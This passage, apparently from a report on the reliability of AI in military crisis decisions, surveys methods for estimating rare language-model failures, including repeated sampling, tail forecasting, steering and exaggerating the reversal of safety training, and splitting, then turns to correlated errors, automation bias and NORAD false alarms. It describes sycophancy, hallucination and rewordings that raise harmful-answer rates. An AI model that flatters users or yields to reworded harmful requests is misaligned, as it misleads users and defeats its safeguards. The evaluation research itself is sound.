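For a self-driving car, Zhao and colleagues suggest basing much of the prior on a separate safety system that performs a simple action, such as stopping the car. Engineers can check this system by conventional methods, even if they can't check the neural network that drives the car. A military could put similar limits around an AI model, but in a crisis there is often no action as safe as stopping a car. For example, a warning system that gives no alert whenever the evidence is uncertain may miss an attack.

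Another source is the record of similar systems. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer started with no opinion about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds again at:

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

A 90 percent prior would therefore require a record of eight earlier systems, each shown to have met its target for critical errors, and no failures. Nobody has published such a record for language models in military use. The next model may also differ too much from its predecessors for their record to apply.

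Simulations, mathematical checks of neural networks and expert judgment could all contribute. Salako and Muhammad describe formal methods for turning expert opinion into probabilities. These methods make the reasoning easier to inspect, but they don't supply evidence that the experts lack. For a learned system that judges crises, a prior of 90 percent would currently be mostly opinion.

### The error rates that testing can support

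For routine judgments that a computer can check automatically, developers can run millions of varied tests, so bounds of around 1 in a million are realistic. If experts must label each case, a large program might manage 3,000 to 30,000 independent cases, which supports bounds between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. For critical cases, a few hundred that are truly different and have agreed answers would be a major achievement. Direct testing can therefore support a bound on the critical error rate of about 1 in 100 today, and perhaps 1 in 1,000 with great effort. These are rough estimates, and they apply only to crises that resemble the test cases.

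Specialists in software reliability are similarly cautious. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can scientifically justify claiming "relatively modest". Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear power guidelines that did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in every 10,000 times the plant needed it.

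A bound of 1 in 100 could still be valuable. In the earlier example, it would limit the yearly risk to about 0.1 percent, a tenth of the risk with system A. But the risk also depends on the people and procedures around the model, which a test of the model alone does not measure. Littlewood and Strigini recommend organizing these so that nobody has to rely on nearly perfect software.

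## Estimating error rates too low to observe

Unless a test is very long, it will probably find no errors in either a system that errs once in 100,000 cases or one that errs once in a billion. Language models usually generate their words partly at random, so testers can learn more from each question. A model that answers correctly may have had a 1 percent chance of answering wrongly, or a one-in-a-million chance, and testers can try to estimate that probability.

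The *elicitation probability* of a query is the chance that the model produces the unwanted behavior when it answers that query once. Researchers have mostly measured it for harmful answers, such as help with a crime, which are fairly easy to recognize. The same mathematics applies to mistakes such as misreading a cargo list.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. They first took one answer to each request, with the model always choosing the most likely next word, and then randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each. A separate model judged which answers were harmful.

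| Model | Harmful when answering once | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% of requests | 99.5% of requests |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B looked at least as safe as Qwen2.5-7B when each model gave only a few answers per request, but less safe after 1,000.

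Llama could produce the 74.0 percent figure even if it rarely gave harmful answers. If every request had a 1 in 7,400 chance of eliciting a harmful answer on each attempt, about 74 percent of requests would get at least one in 10,000 attempts. The judge's mistakes also add up. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers, about 63 percent of requests would get at least one flag even if every answer were harmless. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but a test with one answer per question clearly can't distinguish a model that never errs from one that errs rarely.

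An analyst usually asks a question once. But if a thousand analysts ask similar questions about similar ships, their organization samples the model a thousand times, and one false report may be enough to start an operation.

### Forecasting the worst query

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses elicitation probabilities to forecast behavior that has not appeared in testing. Suppose a developer can test 1,000 queries but expects users to send 100,000. The worst query users send will probably be worse than any the developer tested, because a larger set has more chances to include an unusually bad one, and the method estimates how much worse it will be.

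The developer first measures the elicitation probability p of each test query. One way is to draw many answers and count. If the unwanted answer has a fixed wording, it is faster to read off the probability that the model assigns to each of its words. The developer then converts each p into a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher p gives a higher score. Every score, however large, corresponds to a p between 0 and 1, so extending a trend in the scores can't produce an impossible probability.

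The next step uses the *survival function* S(ψ), the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods, shows that under fairly general conditions the largest of many independent values follows one of three kinds of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores lead to the Gumbel distribution. The logarithm of S then follows a straight line at high scores:

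log S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. Let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds, so that S is 1/n. Then:

−log n = aQ(n) + b

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

Converting the score back into a probability gives:

−log p = e^(−Q(n)) = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a)

Since a is negative, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

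For example, suppose the top 1 percent of test queries have a p of at least 0.000001 and the top 0.1 percent have a p of at least 0.0001. The values of −log p are 13.8 and 9.2, so −log p falls by a third when the number of queries grows tenfold. The forecast continues this pattern:

| Number of queries | −log p | p of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.0001 |
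| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 0.017 |

In a test of 1,000 queries, even the worst query would produce the behavior only about once in 10,000 attempts, so a tester who sampled one answer per query would almost certainly not see it. Among 100,000 queries, the worst would produce it about once in 60 attempts.

The forecast is sensitive to a few extreme test results. If the top 0.1 percent had started at 0.00005 or 0.0002 instead of 0.0001, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 0.006 or 0.039. Fitting the line to ten points makes the forecast less dependent on any one of them, but ten is still a small number.

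### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on the company's Claude models from 2024. A language model wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among up to 90,000 others.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If these figures cover the same forecasts, the 28 percent that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. In many of those misses, the forecast and the true value were probably both tiny, since the average absolute error was always below 0.02.

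A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave estimates that were too low 72 percent of the time. It relied on typical queries, which predicted extreme ones poorly.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, although a model can express the same harmful content in many ways. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues drew 100 to 500 full answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. In 75 percent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

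For accidental war, the total risk may matter more than the risk from the worst query. The total risk is the chance of at least one error when each query is answered once. If each of 100,000 queries has an error probability p of 1 in 100,000, the total risk is 63 percent. Jones and colleagues found that the total risk could be high even when every individual p was low. Their forecasts of the total risk from 1,000 test queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

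The researchers tested forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many queries as they had measured. Forecasting from 1,000 test queries to the 57 million prompts that GenAI.mil had received by May would be a 57,000-fold extrapolation. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at such scales because the line needs to extend only slightly further on a logarithmic graph. That is plausible if the line stays straight, but even a short extension on such a graph can represent a very large number of untested queries.

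### Making the error common on purpose

The forecast requires good estimates of very small elicitation probabilities, which take a great many samples to get by counting. *Importance sampling* reduces the number needed. The tester builds an altered model that makes the error often, collects its answers, and corrects the estimate for the alteration.

Let p(x) now be the probability that the original model gives answer x, and q(x) the probability that the altered model gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if x is an error and 0 if it isn't. The original model's error rate is then:

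Sum of p(x)h(x) = sum of q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the altered model's answers, in which each error counts with the weight p(x)/q(x). With k answers x₁ to xₖ, the estimate is therefore:

Estimated error rate = (1/k) × sum of h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Suppose the altered model makes the error in 250 of 500 answers, and the original model is one five-thousandth as likely to give each of those wrong answers. The original model's estimated error rate is then 250/5,000 divided by 500, or 1 in 10,000. If the tester had drawn the 500 answers from the original model, they would have had a 95 percent chance of seeing no errors.

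Angell and colleagues alter a model by *steering* it. They record the network's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, take the difference between the two averages, and add a multiple of that difference to the network's activity while the model writes. They also mix in the original model's word choices, or switch back to the original model after the opening words. This keeps the altered model similar to the original, so that a few heavily weighted samples don't dominate the estimate.

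The estimates matched direct counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates near 1 in 10,000. However, the direct counts came from 10,000 answers per request, which would contain one error on average at a rate of 1 in 10,000, so they are a rough check on rates that low. Some of the estimates were as low as 5 in a trillion, too low to confirm by counting.

The method also worked for hallucination and for *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Both resemble the error in the ship incident more than harmful instructions do. For each, Angell and colleagues used 20 harmless but leading questions, and importance sampling was at least as accurate as counting at every sample size.

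Rewording a request could change its elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests that weren't meant to trick the models. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28 percent with the worst rewording. A very low estimate for one wording of a question about a manifest would therefore be weak evidence about the wording an analyst types.

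Estimates for many wordings are more useful. Angell and colleagues used 30 percent of the reworded requests to predict the worst elicitation probability among the other 70 percent, and the predictions were close. But they divided the rewordings at random, so nearly every request in the larger group also had a version in the smaller one. Predicting the worst case among requests about new subjects would be harder.

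### Undoing the safety training

Importance sampling can fail badly if the altered model makes different errors from the original. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) shows how this can happen and offers a method that depends less on importance sampling.

Their method uses two versions of a model, M from before some safety training and N from after it. For each possible next word u, they exaggerate the difference between the versions in the unsafe direction:

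log p_α(u) = log p_M(u) + α[log p_M(u) − log p_N(u)] − log Z

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the safety-trained model, and setting it to 0 gives the earlier one. Values above 0 make the failure more common than it was before the safety training.

The tester then looks for a value of α at which the failure is common but not yet almost certain. The tester can find this value without judging any answers, by measuring how far the model's word probabilities have moved. The tester then judges about 1,000 answers drawn at that value. The logarithm of the failure rate tends to fall in a straight line as α decreases, and the tester can calculate the line's slope from the word probabilities of the failed answers. The tester extends the line down to the safety-trained model to estimate its failure rate.

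In the main example, a model has to write code that compares two secret passwords without leaking information through its running time. At an α of 4.5, it failed in 124 of 1,024 answers. If the failure rate fell to a fifth with each step of 1 in α, the safety-trained model, 5.5 steps away, would fail about once in 58,000 answers.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 estimates with direct counts, at rates down to about 1 in 100,000, and 37 of the estimates were within a factor of three. All 41 estimates were for one model with 8 billion parameters, which wrote short pieces of code in response to fixed prompts.

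For longer pieces of code, importance sampling was sometimes far off. In one task its estimate was 77 times too low, because the exaggerated model never produced the same faulty programs as the real one. In another, a single rare failure with a large weight helped to make the estimate 11 times too high. Extending the line worked much better in both cases, although its estimates for other versions of the model on the same two tasks were 5 times too high and 8 times too low. When the exaggerated model produced nearly all the real failures, importance sampling was usually more accurate.

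A tester who has only the estimate cannot tell these situations apart. Reichherzer and colleagues found the missing failures only by comparing their samples with large direct counts, which the method is supposed to make unnecessary. A chatbot steered toward seeing weapons everywhere might likewise misread manifests in crude ways but never make the subtle mistake that would fool an analyst.

### Reaching a rare error in stages

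*Splitting methods* break one very unlikely event into a series of less unlikely ones. If an answer has to pass levels L₁, L₂ and so on before it reaches the error E, then:

P(E) = P(L₁) × P(L₂ | L₁) × … × P(E | last level)

If an error requires passing through six stages, and the chance of reaching each from the one before is 1 in 10, its probability is 1 in a million. The tester draws, say, 1,000 samples, discards those that don't reach the first stage, and makes varied copies of the rest to get back to 1,000. Repeating this at each stage takes about 6,000 samples, while directly counting errors would take around 10 million samples to see ten.

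Researchers are still developing such methods on very simple problems. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton introduced *low-probability estimation* for language models. They fed random strings to small models and estimated how often a particular word would be the model's top choice. These frequencies ranged from once in 100,000 inputs to once in a billion, and they checked their estimates by running the models on about 4.3 billion inputs.

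*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), the source of this history, applies splitting to the same problem. Wu and Hilton's importance sampling often found no input that produced the rarest words, so it returned an estimate of zero. Another of their methods, which recombined parts of the model's internal activity as if they were independent, avoided the zeros but gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest words. Parulekar and Liu also work with internal activity, and their levels measure how close the chosen word is to becoming the model's top choice. Their estimates were less biased but more scattered. They tested only models with one to four layers, and some of the internal states the method reaches may not correspond to any text a user could type. They warn that the estimates do not certify a model as safe.

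*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method that adds up weights instead of multiplying probabilities. The model writes many answers at once. The method pauses it partway through, groups similar unfinished answers, copies those in sparse groups and drops some in crowded ones. The copies share the weight of the originals. For example, if ten copies share a weight of 1 in 100 and three of them end in the error, they add 3 in 1,000 to the estimate. The estimate is right on average however the answers are grouped, but good grouping makes it more precise.

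The gain so far is modest. In Liu and colleagues' detailed example, a small story-writing model produced toxic text about once in 80,000 answers. The best version of the method was about twice as efficient as direct sampling. Grouping the answers at random made the method more than five times less efficient. Even the best version's estimates varied between runs by more than the estimate itself.

Its main advantage is that the samples remain useful if the tester changes the definition of an error. A model altered to produce one kind of error may never produce another. When Liu and colleagues widened their definition of toxic text, their old samples still gave estimates within 15 percent of the direct count, while estimates from two methods that used altered sampling were about 60 percent too low. This could help after a near miss, when investigators often learn of an error that nobody had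 thought to look for.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) finds rare answers by repeated revision. A program cuts an answer at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and keeps or rejects the result by a rule that favors answers with extreme scores. It then corrects the probability estimate for this bias. In a search for hard-to-read text from a tiny model trained on children's stories, the method could estimate probabilities far lower than direct sampling could with the same amount of generated text. Many of the most extreme examples repeated a syllable dozens of times, so a search guided by a score can find answers that meet the definition of the rare event but aren't what the tester had in mind.

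### Scoring estimates of tiny probabilities

Researchers must decide what counts as a good estimate before comparing these methods. Suppose the true error rate is 1 in a million, and one method estimates zero while another estimates 1 in 100,000. By squared error, a common measure, the estimate of zero is 81 times better, even though a military relying on it would conclude that the error never happens.

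It makes more sense to compare ratios, so that an estimate ten times too high counts equally at every scale. Wu and Hilton used a penalty of this kind. If r is the true rate divided by the estimate, the penalty is:

r − log r − 1

An estimate ten times too high has a penalty of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a penalty of 6.7. This suits safety work, where an underestimate is usually worse. But an estimate of zero has an infinite penalty, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates using the known true rates, which a tester doesn't have outside an experiment.

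Parulekar and Liu propose a penalty that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more heavily to count underestimates than overestimates. When both counted about equally, their splitting method did best on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, the older method that gave high estimates did best. A military choosing a method has to weigh the same two errors, since an overestimate could keep a useful system out of service and an underestimate could let a dangerous one in.

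The "true" rates are also uncertain. An event with a probability of one in a billion occurs on average only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so chance alone can easily raise or lower the count by half.

### Who can use these methods

Most of the methods need more access than an ordinary customer has.

| Method | Access needed | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting, by Jones and colleagues | Word probabilities, or many answers to each query | Claude models from 2024 |
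| Importance sampling, by Angell and colleagues | The model's weights | Five models, most with 7 billion parameters or more |
| Exaggerated training, by Reichherzer and colleagues | Word probabilities from two versions of the model | One model with 8 billion parameters |
| Splitting, by Parulekar and Liu | Internal activity | Models with one to four layers |
| Weighted copies, by Liu and colleagues | Internal activity, for the best results | A small story model and two larger models |
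| Repeated revision, by Dorman and colleagues | Answers only, plus a score that rises gradually toward the error | A tiny story model |

A developer has all of this access to its own models, but a military that uses a commercial model may not. The military could ask the developer to run the tests, although it would then depend on a company with an interest in the result. Repeated revision avoids this problem, but it needs a gradual score, which is hard to design for a misread manifest. Since a cargo list either includes weapons components or doesn't, it is unclear what would count as a half-wrong reading.

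The models in the table are also much simpler than the ones a military would use now. Angell and colleagues tested only single exchanges with models that answer without a separate reasoning stage. They describe how to extend their method to reasoning models and longer conversations but have not tried it.

### Misreading an adversary

A forecast of how often a system will misread an adversary in a crisis depends on three assumptions: that the test queries resemble those the system will receive in use, that the judge recognizes errors, and that the tail of the distribution keeps the same shape beyond the range observed in testing.

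The test queries are unlikely to resemble those of a real crisis. Jones and colleagues did not study this problem, which is known as distribution shift. They suggest using past queries, which is sensible for a chatbot that answers millions of similar questions a day, but a military has no queries from a crisis that hasn't happened yet.

The judge's task is also much harder than recognizing a harmful instruction, which a person or a model can usually do from the text alone. The sentence "the ship is carrying weapons components" looks the same whether it is true or false, so the judge needs facts that the model being tested may not have had. Even experts may disagree about what an adversary intends, so testers may have to invent cases and set the correct answers in advance.

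The judge's mistakes also limit how low an error rate the tester can measure, just as wrong labels do in a benchmark. Importance sampling doesn't remove this limit, because it estimates how often the judge would flag the original model's answers, including correct answers flagged by mistake.

The shape of the tail can change without warning if some errors are systematic. In the earlier forecasting example, suppose that one query in 10,000 belongs to a type that the model always gets wrong, such as pictures of an ally's tanks that look like the enemy's. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90 percent chance of containing none of these. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries would then still be 0.017, because the other queries contain no sign of the problem, even though about ten of the 100,000 would be certain to produce an error.

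The methods are therefore better suited to random errors than to systematic ones. Hägele and colleagues found that errors become more random as models reason for longer, which is encouraging, but they didn't test judgments about an adversary. A model that mistook the Norwegian rocket for a Trident missile might have made the same mistake every time.

Most of these problems disappear for a single written scenario with a known answer. Importance sampling and splitting can estimate how often a model gets that scenario wrong without assuming anything about other queries, as long as the judge is reliable and the sampling reaches the real errors. The resulting estimate is e(s) for one situation s in the formula for expected conflicts. The frequency of such situations and the number of others that nobody has written down remain unknown.

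### Comparing two systems

It is easier to tell which of two systems errs more often in the same scenarios than to measure either error rate exactly. If a method underestimates both rates by a factor of five, the ratio between the estimates is still correct. Suppose the estimates are 1 in 10,000 for one system and 1 in 100,000 for the other, and each could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. The first system's error rate would be between about 1.1 and 90 times the second's. If the estimates differed only by a factor of two, either system could have the higher error rate.

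In Reichherzer and colleagues' password example, a typical test of 2,000 answers from each version of the model found no failures, so a developer couldn't tell whether the safety training had helped. Direct counting required a few hundred thousand answers in total to show that the training had made rare failures rarer. The researchers' method estimated both rates from about 1,000 judged answers and a larger number of unjudged ones.

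Small differences between models are harder to detect. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to predict which of two models would write the more dangerous query for the same computing budget. The forecasts were right 63 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for always picking the more common winner. When the true probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79 percent of the time.

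A comparison between models also applies only to the scenarios tested. A model that misreads invented manifests less often than another could still be worse at recognizing a research rocket.

Jones and colleagues suggest monitoring the highest elicitation probabilities while a system is in use, which would reduce dependence on old test data. A military could rerun a sample of each day's queries many times and send those with conflicting answers to an analyst. If such queries became more common in the first days of a crisis, commanders would have a reason to rely less on the system. They would get no such warning if the model gave the same wrong answer to a query every time.

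## Whether separate checks make up for unreliable parts

Redundancy, or using several checks on the same judgment, seems to get around the limits of testing. Suppose an AI system and an analyst each examine incoming reports, and each accepts 1 percent of the false ones. If their mistakes are independent, both accept a false report in 1 in 10,000 cases (0.01 × 0.01). It takes 30,000 error-free trials to support that rate for a single system, but only a few thousand trials to measure a 1 percent miss rate for each check.

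This calculation goes wrong if there are *common-cause failures*, in which one cause makes several supposedly separate checks fail together. For example, the system and the analyst might both rely on the same forged cargo list. Suppose each check misses a share p of false reports, and a share β of those misses comes from causes that defeat every check at once. The chance that two checks both miss is then:

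βp + [(1 − β)p]²

If p is 1 percent and β is a tenth, this is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 1 in 900.

| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | Both of two checks miss | All of three checks miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | 1 in 900 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |

If β is a tenth or more, a third check adds almost nothing. The result depends mainly on β, which is hard to measure because joint misses are rare. About 2,800 planted false reports would probably reveal a β of a tenth. But to show directly that the two checks together miss no more than 1 in 10,000, testers again need 30,000 trials without a joint miss. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at very low failure rates, and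 that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to replace experiments.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In *N-version programming*, several people write the same program separately, and the computer takes a majority vote of the results. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested program.

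Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, when about 127 would be expected if they failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia failed 323 tests, and one from California also failed all of those tests.

The students worked separately but made some of the same mistakes. More than one, for example, forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, and that ordinary testing may remove individual slips but leave shared misconceptions. If this is also true of AI, β could rise as systems improve.

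Redundancy still helped a great deal. By the published counts, a program picked at random failed about once in 1,400 tests, and a random pair failed together about once in 77,000. If failures had been independent, a pair would have failed together once in 2.7 million tests, so assuming independence would have underestimated the rate by a factor of about 36. The programs were short and all solved the same problem, and Knight and Leveson say they don't know whether the result extends to other programs.

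### Language models that give the same wrong answer

Language models have made it cheap to write extra versions of a program, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with using several versions again. A military could also have one model check another's reading of a manifest. The check fails if both models give the same wrong answer, because nobody sees a disagreement to investigate.

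Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistake on multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often, but models from different companies also shared errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

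More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong, even after the researchers accounted for shared companies and designs. A more accurate pair can still share fewer wrong answers overall. If two models each err on 20 percent of questions, independently, and give the same wrong answer half the time when both err, they share a wrong answer on 2 percent of questions. If they each err on 5 percent, again independently, and give the same wrong answer 80 percent of the time when both err, they share one on only 0.2 percent. The second pair is safer, but disagreement reveals only 20 percent of its joint errors, compared with 50 percent for the first pair.

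Some of the agreement probably comes from faulty tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same answer and were marked wrong. On six of those seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. But most questions had a single correct answer, so mistakes in the key are unlikely to explain all the agreement.

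*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that reflects both how often two models are both wrong and how often they then give the same wrong answer. The rate of agreement when both are wrong covers only the second. Each model answers a question five times, which gives 25 pairs of answers. The measure excludes pairs in which both answers are right and is the share of the remaining pairs in which both models give the same wrong answer. If one model gives a wrong answer four times, the other gives the same wrong answer three times, and their other answers are right, two pairs are excluded and the share is 12 out of 23, or 52 percent.

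Correlated errors can also distort tests of a model's accuracy. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it made the same mistakes.

### Reviewers who defer to the machine

People and machines make different mistakes, so a human reviewer should be a more independent check than a second model. But the reviewer stops being independent if the machine's answer influences the review. In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, volunteers followed an automated aid even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

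Suppose a system errs in 1 percent of cases, and a careful reviewer misses a tenth of its errors. Together they let through 1 error in 1,000 cases. If the reviewer comes to trust the system and accepts half of its answers unchecked, 55 percent of the errors get through, or about 1 in 180 cases.

A military could reduce this dependence by having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's. The reviewers would also need evidence that the machine didn't select, because otherwise the same omission might lead both them and the machine to the same error. But every case would then take about as much human work as it did without the machine.

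### The NORAD alarms

The American missile warning system of 1979 and 1980 shows how well separate checks can work. It used satellites that detect the heat of a missile's exhaust and ground radars that track the missile itself. Few harmless events can set off both. For example, the sunlight that caused the Soviet satellites' false alarm in 1983 would not have looked like a missile on radar.

In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report to the Senate Armed Services Committee, Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted the alarms. Officers first discussed an unclear signal in a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, more senior people joined a threat assessment conference. The next level, a missile attack conference, would have included the president.

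| | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine display conferences | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Display conferences on possible threats | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conferences | 0 | 0 |

*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, lists a third threat assessment conference in 1980, on 6 June.

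The alarm of 3 June began when a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines, although NORAD said it had no sign of a launch. Officers at all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different command posts were receiving different numbers.

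NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending messages in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty chip had changed some of the zeros to 2s, and NORAD had no display of what it was sending. The chip came after the sensors in the chain, so it could not affect their readings. The satellites and one type of radar also sent their data directly to all four main command posts. The other radars reported only to NORAD, so a fault at NORAD could have affected all the data the other posts got from those radars.

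Using two kinds of sensor helps much less when a real missile causes the alarm. On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four missiles from submarines in a training exercise, and the projected path of one appeared to put the United States within its reach. More sensors could have confirmed that the missile existed without showing that the launch was harmless.

The checks may also be less independent in a crisis. According to the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, cited by Barrett and colleagues, NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and any two were enough for a high-confidence warning. If intelligence already suggested an attack, a false alarm from one sensor could have been enough to produce such a warning. NORAD also considered treating the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, so a sensor failure could also have supported the alarm.

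### Estimating accidents from near misses

Near misses can help to estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened. A *fault tree* works backwards from the accident to the events that could produce it. Analysts add the rates of alternative causes and multiply by the probabilities of the conditions that must also hold. For inadvertent nuclear war, a simplified version is:

Yearly rate = false alarms a year × P(alarm reaches the leaders) × P(leaders launch)

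Barrett and colleagues had American records from 1977 to 1983 for the first term, but almost no data on the last. As in Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a method that has never failed, n situations without an accident put the estimated chance of one next time at:

1 / (n + 2)

They knew of only one leader who had considered launching in response to a false alarm, Yeltsin in 1995, so the formula gives a 1 in 3 chance of a launch in calm times. They had no applicable case from a crisis, so the formula gives 1 in 2 for crises. These figures mainly reflect a lack of evidence and are little help in predicting how leaders would behave.

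The model's average estimate was a 2 percent chance of inadvertent war between the United States and Russia each year. The 90 percent interval ran from 0.02 to 7 percent, so its upper end was 350 times its lower end. When Barrett and colleagues assumed that leaders would never launch during calm periods, the interval ran from 0.001 to 5 percent, and that ratio rose to 5,000. No such war occurred in the 37 years they considered, but this rules out only rates above about 8 percent.

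The formula also limits what near misses can reveal. Suppose a military records the following numbers of serious false alarms over 20 years and catches them all:

| False alarms in 20 years | Estimated chance of an accident per alarm | Estimated chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 2.5% |
| 20 | 1 in 22 | 4.5% |
| 200 | 1 in 202 | 5.0% |

Increasing the number of false alarms a hundredfold only doubles the estimated yearly risk. More alarms mean more chances for an accident, but they also provide more evidence that the military catches them, and the two effects largely cancel. Similarly, in Barrett and colleagues' model, reducing false alarms lowered the risk less than proportionally.

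### Strong checks or a thin margin

A long record of caught errors can therefore mean either that the checks work well or that disaster keeps coming close. Hart and Goldwater took the first view of the false alarms of June 1980, writing that the United States had not been close to nuclear war because people had correctly judged the false data and prevented any irrevocable step. GAO wrote that the recent false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis", and told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both views could be right, because even reversible precautions can alarm an opponent.

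To tell strong checks from a thin margin, investigators need to know how many checks remained when the error was caught. The margin is wide if the first of five checks stops nearly every false report, and thin if false reports often reach the last one. In the 2026 ship incident, aircraft were already in the air when the error was caught. Investigators also need to know whether a planned check caught the error or someone happened to notice it, and how much time was left.

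The number of errors that no check caught also matters, but ordinary records don't include it. A military could plant false reports in exercises and count how many get past each check and how many get past two. This would measure β directly, at least for the kinds of error the testers thought to plant. But planted reports are dangerous. The 1979 alarm came from simulated data in the live system, and the alarm of 6 June 1980 happened while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault of 3 June.

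An error that recurs after a fix is another sign of a thin margin of safety. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), NORAD changed its program after 3 June to recognize the error, but the program did not immediately identify it when it recurred on 6 June.

Much of this evidence doesn't exist or isn't public. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of false messages caused by computer and communications faults, although its spokesmen guessed that there were two or three a year. Barrett and colleagues note that NORAD has not released false alarm rates since the mid-1980s.

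### Limiting what an output can trigger

A military can also restrict what happens after an error, so that safety depends less on an error rate that nobody can measure. Suppose a system makes 100 critical judgments a year, and the rules keep the chance that a given error leads to conflict below 1 in 100,000. The expected number of conflicts is then at most 0.001 a year, even if the system is wrong every time. In the formula for expected conflicts, the rules limit c(s), so this maximum holds for any value of e(s).

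Knight and Leveson describe a simple use of separate checks on Swedish railways. Two programs controlled the signals, and any disagreement between them turned the lights red, so no one had to work out which program was right.

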